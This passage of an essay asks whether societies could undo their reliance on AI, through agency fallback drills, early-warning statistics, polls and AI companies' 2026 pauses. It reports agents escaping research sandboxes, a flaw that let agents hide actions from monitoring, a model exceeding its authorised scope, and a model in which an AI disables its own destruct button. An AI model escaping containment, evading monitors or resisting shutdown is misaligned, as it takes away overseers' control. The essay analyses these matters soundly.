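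Getting through a one-day outage is also much easier than giving up a system for good. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 applications a day and can process 2,200 with its software but only 500 by hand. A day without the software would leave a backlog of 1,500, which the agency could clear in seven and a half days once the software was back. If it gave up the software permanently, the backlog would grow by 1,500 every day until it had four times as many staff, and hiring and training them might take years. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux lists the cost and complexity of removing AI among the reasons a loss of human agency could become permanent.

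Outages are common enough to learn from. Financial Express cites a commercial tracker that recorded 18 major failures at four large cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026, after 44 in the previous six years. Governments could ask every affected agency to report how much of its normal work it kept doing during an outage, and how. This would cost little and would start a record of fallback capacity.

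### Authority and coordination

Legal authority is easier to check than skill, because much of it is written down in laws and contracts. The European Union's AI Act will require that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to halt them safely, once its rules for those systems apply. Poland's government scrapped its formula for scoring unemployed people five years after introducing it, following a court's objection, so states can remove at least a fairly simple system.

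Companies that supply AI agents may promise less than their customers assume. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) propose 16 indicators for assessing these companies, including whether they can halt an agent quickly and repair the harm it has done. They tried the indicators on 21 public Microsoft documents. Microsoft took reversibility seriously in its research, but its public commitments on emergency shutdown and remedies for people harmed were weaker than those on testing and security products. The test covered only what Microsoft has published, and the company may be able to do more than it has promised.

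The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 come closer than outages do to testing whether people can stop together. An outage can't test this, because it stops everyone at once and nobody loses customers to a rival that carries on.

A group's ability to coordinate can depend on a single member. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how people often join in only after enough others have. Suppose ten hospitals would like to stop using an AI system. The first will stop whatever the others do, the second will stop once one has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten will stop. But if the first hospital also waits for another to stop, all ten will keep the system, even though the other nine are as willing to stop as before.

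Asking each hospital whether it wanted to stop would reveal no difference between the two groups. A better survey question would be how many others would have to stop first. If the answers showed that the hospitals were waiting for one another, they could sign an agreement that took effect only when all ten had joined, if competition law allowed it.

### A fallback drill

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to benchmark their capacity to restore human decision-making. They say restoring it would require keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. An agency could measure much of this with a drill.

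Once a year, the benefits agency could choose a few offices at random and, without warning, have them handle new claims for four weeks without AI. The system would keep running in the background, hidden from the caseworkers, so that a supervisor could step in if someone was about to lose money they urgently needed. The agency would mix in some invented claims containing errors. It would then record how many claims staff completed, how many planted errors they caught, how long it took to get permission to switch off the system, and what the exercise cost. These are invented results from two such drills:

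| | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completed in week 1, as a share of normal | 50% | 35% |
| Claims completed in week 4, as a share of normal | 85% | 40% |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 55% |
| Time to get permission | 2 days | 2 days |

In the first year, staff are out of practice but recover quickly. By the fourth year they hardly improve in a month, which suggests that many of them never learned the work or that the agency has too few people. A one-day drill would have missed most of this change. The legal power to stop is the same in both years, so an audit of the rules alone would have found nothing wrong.

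Random days without AI, like those in the Polish clinics, would be a cheaper alternative. They would measure unaided skill and keep people in practice, but they could hurt the people served on those days. If AI raised the share of patients in whom adenomas are found from 25% to 30%, making one day in ten AI-free would mean finding adenomas in about five fewer patients per thousand. A loss of that size may be too great in a cancer clinic but acceptable in an office that sorts planning applications.

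Staff might rehearse for the drill. This would be welcome, since the agency wants to keep people in practice, unless it trained one special team and let everyone else forget how to do the work. Choosing offices at random would make it harder to rely on such a team.

### Tipping points and early-warning signals

A yearly drill could come too late if the ability to do without AI collapsed suddenly. This could happen if the decline passed a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change reinforces itself. For example, an agency might lose so many experienced caseworkers that nobody had time to train new ones, which would make it lose skill even faster.

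*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which good decisions require both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make an effort to learn also add to the shared knowledge, but accurate AI agents give them less reason to make that effort. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that, in the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but very accurate AI makes them worse off, and the stock of shared knowledge can have a tipping point. The result is theoretical and the working paper has not been peer reviewed, so it is more a reason to watch for a collapse of shared knowledge than evidence that one is near.

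Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Let *x*(*t*) be how far something, such as an agency's backlog, is from its usual level in week *t*. A simple model is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + noise,

where *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains a week later. If the backlog is 100 claims above normal and *a* is 0.5, it will be about 12 above normal after three weeks. If *a* is 0.9, it will still be 73 above normal.

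Disturbances that last longer pile up, so *x* also varies more. If the noise has a variance of 1 and is independent from week to week, the long-run variance *V* of *x* satisfies *V* = *a*²*V* + 1, which gives

*V* = 1/(1 − *a*²).

The variance is 1.33 when *a* is 0.5 and 5.26 when *a* is 0.9. It grows without limit as *a* approaches 1, where the system stops recovering. The correlation between one week and the next, which equals *a*, also rises. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and reported in 2011 that warning signs of this kind had appeared more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing.

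*a* is harder to estimate for institutions than for lakes, partly because many institutional statistics are yearly. The standard error of an estimate from *n* observations is roughly √((1 − *a*²)/*n*). With 20 years of data and a true value of 0.5, it is about 0.19, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Four years of weekly data would reduce the standard error to about 0.06, but the institution might change a good deal in that time.

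The size of the shocks varies too. If *a* stays at 0.5 but a recession makes the variance of the noise four times as large, *V* rises to 5.33, almost the same as if *a* had risen to 0.9. The correlation between weeks can help tell the two apart, but not if the shocks themselves last for months, as recessions do. An agency that signs a contract to automate everything next year may also cross a threshold with no gradual slowing beforehand.

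AI could even make the signal misleading. If an AI system cleared each backlog faster than people ever did, *a* would fall and the agency would look more resilient while its staff were losing the ability to work without the system. To detect that loss, the agency would have to measure how fast it recovers when the AI is off. The change between weeks 1 and 4 of the drill is a crude measure of this.

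### Electricity, writing and AI

One could object that irreversible dependence on AI would be nothing new. Rich countries could not give up electricity without disaster, and hardly anyone would want to give up writing, yet few people think humanity has lost control of its future because of either.

Experience with earlier tools supports part of this objection. Plato worried about what writing would do to people's minds. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, which found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among people who used technology, although cognitive decline may itself cause people to stop using it. They think generative AI might differ because it composes thoughts for people as well as storing information and calculating,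 but they regard this as a hypothesis with only weak support so far.

The objection also shows that reversibility should not require being able to live without a tool. Germany and France both depend on electricity but generate it very differently. People could also depend on AI permanently and still change course, if they could give the systems new goals, replace them with others and check that the change had worked. People's ability to work without AI would then matter mainly for checking and for emergencies.

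Depending on a system that makes choices creates difficulties that depending on electricity doesn't. Everyone notices a power failure, but an AI system that has begun to choose badly may go on producing plausible decisions. The people who have to decide whether to keep it may be relying on its advice. A capable enough system might also resist being changed. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the system would often disable its own destruct button.

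People already depend on others to make choices for them. Passengers can't fly the plane, and few voters could set interest rates. This is tolerable because pilots and central bankers answer to the law and need the rest of society as much as it needs them, and because other people can check their work and be trained to replace them. Dependence on AI would differ in kind if those safeguards disappeared, especially if only similar AI systems could check or replace the ones in use. Where people can still check and replace AI systems, the difference looks more like one of degree.

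The benefits agency could also test this in another week by leaving the AI on and changing one of its instructions, such as which claims to treat as urgent. Caseworkers could then check a sample of claims by hand to see whether the decisions had changed as intended. If they could find out only by asking the AI, the director could not be sure that her instructions had any effect.

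## Who directs the development of AI

The director of the benefits agency at least has the authority to switch off one system. It is less clear who could slow or redirect the development of AI itself. A handful of companies carry it out, and they often argue that rivals would go ahead if they stopped. In 2026 employees, chief executives and legislators all tried to change the pace of development, so the year is a good case for trying all three tests.

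### What Americans say about the pace

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so American opinion is a reasonable place to start, though it is a narrow basis for conclusions about humanity. In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, nearly two-thirds of adults said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

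Two earlier polls made people choose between caution and speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) summarises one, the Axios Harris poll, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports the other.

| Poll | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, American public | Get AI right even if progress is slower / advance rapidly despite mistakes | 77% / 23% |
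| December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks / develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% / 20% |
| September 2026, American adults | Too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |

The first question was likely to favour caution, because hardly anyone wants to get AI wrong. The second gives a better reason for speed, yet about as few people chose speed. More than a quarter chose the middle option in the third, but that question measures only opinions about the present pace. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose every measure to slow it down.

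When pollsters ask about China separately, people tend to want AI developed cautiously but also want to stay ahead. YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults in mid-September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents generally wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

These answers are compatible. Suppose an American would most like the United States and China both to slow down, would next prefer that neither did, and most fears that only the United States will. She would say that AI is moving too fast and that her country must stay ahead. To learn whether she would support a joint slowdown, a pollster would have to ask her about one that included some way of checking that China complied.

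In a 2023 YouGov poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% of 1,001 American voters already wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In a second poll that year, a majority rejected the argument that it is "better us than China" in each of five wordings, Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported.

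Americans agree much less about who should act. In the Fox poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. That same month, Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reported a poll of 2,257 likely voters in which 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. Demand Progress, which commissioned the poll, campaigns against attempts to block state AI laws. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Some voters may dislike the companies' influence but trust politicians even less. About four in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC that they trusted neither party on AI.

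AI is probably advancing faster than most Americans want. The size of the majority favoring caution varies with how poll questions are worded, but a majority has remained. The polls don't show how much people would give up for a slower pace, because none of the questions specified what they would lose.

### What changed under pressure

METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a worried public had much influence over the pace of AI development, one might expect it to have slowed since 2023. The pace might have risen even more without that worry, so the estimate doesn't prove that policy doesn't respond to public opinion at all, but it is hard to see any sign of a response here.

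Laws have had more effect. In July 2025 the US Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill, and that autumn California's governor signed SB 53. Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* calls it the first AI safety legislation in the United States. The law requires large developers to publish safety policies and follow them, and to publish documents describing their models. Transformer considers it hardly burdensome. New York enacted a similar law that December. Neither law limits how fast anyone can develop AI. The European Union's AI Act goes further, but in 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

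Congress has been slower than the states. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions with Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as loss of control. Members of both parties have since proposed measures, but Pointer wrote in October that none was likely to advance soon, with Congress in recess before the midterm elections.

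People inside the companies got a quicker answer. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists the letter among the calls that came before OpenAI's own proposal. In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked AI companies, including his own, to slow down. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed, and supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay.

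This sequence doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's mind. OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident involving its AI agents in the same month as the letter, and that incident could have persuaded the executives by itself. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the companies were pausing for safety or making a strategic retreat.

Recruitment gives a better reason to think employees matter. In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei says that to spread good practices, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates will name whatever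 practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

Employees have this power because their skills are scarce, so it is a small example of implicit alignment. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, so the people with the most direct influence over the pace of AI development may be among the first to lose that influence.

Governments have mostly responded with promises. In late September, the leading American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal and external reviews. According to Inc. Russia, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed a few days earlier to share information about AI threats and coordinate their safety efforts. Trump then said that the United States would not slow down, because it was well ahead of China. In the Associated Press poll taken that week, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

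Investors continued to fund AI in 2026. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reported in December that AI-related debt issuance had passed $500 billion for the year. The technology giants that run the largest data centres had issued $279 billion of this, more than two and a half times their total for 2025.

Lenders have become choosier, though. In three months, the premium for bearing the credit risk of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose by 5.57 percentage points. An increase that large would add about $56 million a year to the cost of borrowing $1 billion. Higher borrowing costs may slow some companies more than any law has so far, but lenders are presumably worried about repayment, not about whether the public wants slower AI.

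### Stopping for a few weeks

OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses and delays in 2026. These are the four largest:

| Decision | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models (summer) | A security incident, and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in its next model | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models (September) | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
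| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October (September) | Internal safety tests | Planned release cancelled |
| Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model (November) | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks |

Legislators and outside experts were pressing for a slowdown, but in each case the company itself decided when to stop, what to stop and when to start again.

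All the training pauses were partial. In the first, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models it meant to release (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). OpenAI said it had not halted all research. Amodei likewise acknowledges that smaller research projects continue at Anthropic and will make up some of the lost time (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

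The September pause looks like a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and the agents found software flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, which it said was "11 days" after the pause began (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*).

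Outside checks on the loop are weaker. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

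The shelved release is stronger evidence of restraint than a short pause, because OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a commercial liability, so shelving it may show only that OpenAI's testing works, as when a car company cancels a model with faulty brakes.

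Anthropic's delay is similarly ambiguous. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. But slower training could also help Anthropic's profits. Világgazdaság points out that only 27% of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving models that brought in revenue. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it went public, though one day's trading can have many causes.

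The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. If a company progresses twice as fast as it did a year ago but makes no progress for six weeks, it still achieves as much in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to in 92. It would have to stop for half the year to return to its old annual rate.

OpenAI's rivals only partly followed its slowdown. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. In September, however, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared that month to a yellow flag in a motor race, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement.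 After OpenAI shelved its October release, Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans.

None of the four decisions took away anything people already used. They are evidence that companies can hold back their next step for a few weeks, but they don't show whether anyone could withdraw AI systems that millions of people rely on.

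### Whether they could stop together

OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). A company that would slow down if its rivals did may carry on because it can't see what they are doing.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and raise them as safety methods improve. They want to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N to the *N* pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

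(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N))^(1/*N*).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted. One reason is that models cut text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a sentence the same total probability, 1 in 2²⁴. The model that cuts it into 12 pieces has a perplexity of 2^(24/12) = 4, while the one that cuts it into 24 has a perplexity of 2^(24/24) = 2, although both predicted the sentence equally well. Researchers can correct for this by using the same unit of text for every model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki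 also accepts that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from letting a model reason step by step, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the figures come from its internal code.

Even an imperfect shared measure would still help. The larger gap is that OpenAI's proposal, as Constantin notes, does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The ozone treaty worked partly because it answered such questions.

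Amodei wants the law to require that government agencies, or organisations they license, test models and have the power to block them. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work.

The waiting period would matter more as AI research sped up. If each model helps to build its successor and the work takes 120 days, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days. If automation cut the work to 10 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from 10 days to 100. However fast the work became, a developer could complete at most about four cycles a year (365/90), compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. But the developer could keep using the previous model for research during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller.

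*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as others were catching up. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Both points are fair, though they concern how to design the rules as much as whether to have them.

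Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes to stop developing AI. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to lead a competition in good safety practice, and that the standard it sets is still far too low.

### Competition, a few people or slow institutions

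These events support at least three accounts of who directs AI's development.

One view is that competition sets the pace of AI development and people merely approve it. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, describes companies and countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, we would expect short, partial pauses, continued investment, and leaders who justify speed by pointing to a rival. Most of what happened in 2026 fits this view. The shelved release and Anthropic's delay fit less well, unless they also served the companies' own interests, which they may have. It would be strong evidence against this view if a company gave up a profitable lead for a year and its rivals did not take its place.

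Another possibility is that a few executives and officials set the pace. If so, important decisions should trace back to particular people and change when those people change their minds. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Trump could set his government against a slowdown with one remark, even though most adults seemed to want one. In August OpenAI and Meta faced similar competition but chose differently, which suggests that competition alone did not determine their choices. But OpenAI had just suffered a security incident, so different executives in its position might have paused too. The same executives say they can't slow down much by themselves, and if that is true, their power is more limited than it seems.

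Basu thinks the more realistic danger is that a handful of very rich people will use AI to rule everyone else, so he recommends a tax on extreme wealth. His article supports both accounts. They are compatible because competition might determine who survives while a few people decide what the survivors do.

The hopeful account is that institutions are slow but working. If so, rules should become stricter and outsiders should see more after each failure. The defeat of the ban on state laws, California's legislation, the talks with China and METR's reviews fit this account, but the EU's postponement and an accord that nobody can enforce fit it badly. The account is hard to refute because its supporters can answer any lack of progress by asking for more time. The treaty on CFCs, for example, came thirteen years after the first warning. A fairer version would set a deadline, such as the end of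 2028, for at least one country with a leading AI company to have a binding limit on training or deployment.

The evidence seems to favour a mixture of the first two accounts. A few executives make the decisions, but competition limits their choices. They have shown that they can choose delays of weeks, but nobody has yet shown that a year's delay is possible. Elected institutions can still stop some things, such as the ban on state laws, but they have had little effect on the pace of development.

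### Tracking the companies' power

More systematic records would make it easier to judge between these accounts. Researchers have proposed an AI Power Disparity Index to track how power shifts between technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. They have designed the framework but have not yet produced any scores.

The index builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's analysis of power as a relationship between two actors. For each pair, it would record the resources one can draw on, the means it uses, which of the other's actions it can affect and by how much. It would also record what it costs the first to apply pressure and the second to resist. Here is how some of the relationships in this section might look:

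| Power of | Over | Resources | Means | Actions it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Governments | Money, models, expertise | Lobbying, advice, voluntary promises | Which rules pass |
| Governments | AI companies | Legal authority, contracts | Laws, purchasing | Testing, disclosure, release |
| Employees | AI companies | Scarce skills | Letters, resignations | Safety practices, pace |

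The size of an actor's effect on a decision is how much the actor changes the probability of an outcome. Suppose a bill on mandatory testing has a 50% chance of passing if AI companies stay silent and a 20% chance if they oppose it. Their power over that decision is 30 percentage points. If the bill's chance of passing against their opposition later falls to 5%, their power has grown to 45 points, even if they spend no more on lobbying. By the same reasoning, California's law may have had little effect on companies that already published safety policies.

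Estimating how much a company would lose by ignoring people could reveal changes that other figures miss. For example, a company would lose less by ignoring its researchers as AI took over their work, even if just as many of them signed the next letter.

Nobody can observe these probabilities, so the proposal relies on experts. In the Delphi method, they answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds until the answers settle. Their estimates would be open to the same doubts as V-Dem's ratings of democracy. It would help to tie the estimates to things anyone can count, such as how many releases a regulator delayed, how often evaluators got the access they asked for, and how much evidence companies redacted from evaluators' reports.

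The proposal treats the technology sector as one group for now, though its designers acknowledge that such groups have internal divisions. An index that did not divide the sector could not distinguish executives from employees, or one company from its rivals, so it would be of little use for detecting rule by a few executives.

The index would also miss competitive pressure, because it counts influence only when it moves others in a direction the influencer wants. When OpenAI releases a better model and Google speeds up in response, OpenAI has changed what Google does, but presumably not in the way it wanted. Each company could be forcing the other to go faster, and the index would record no power on either side.
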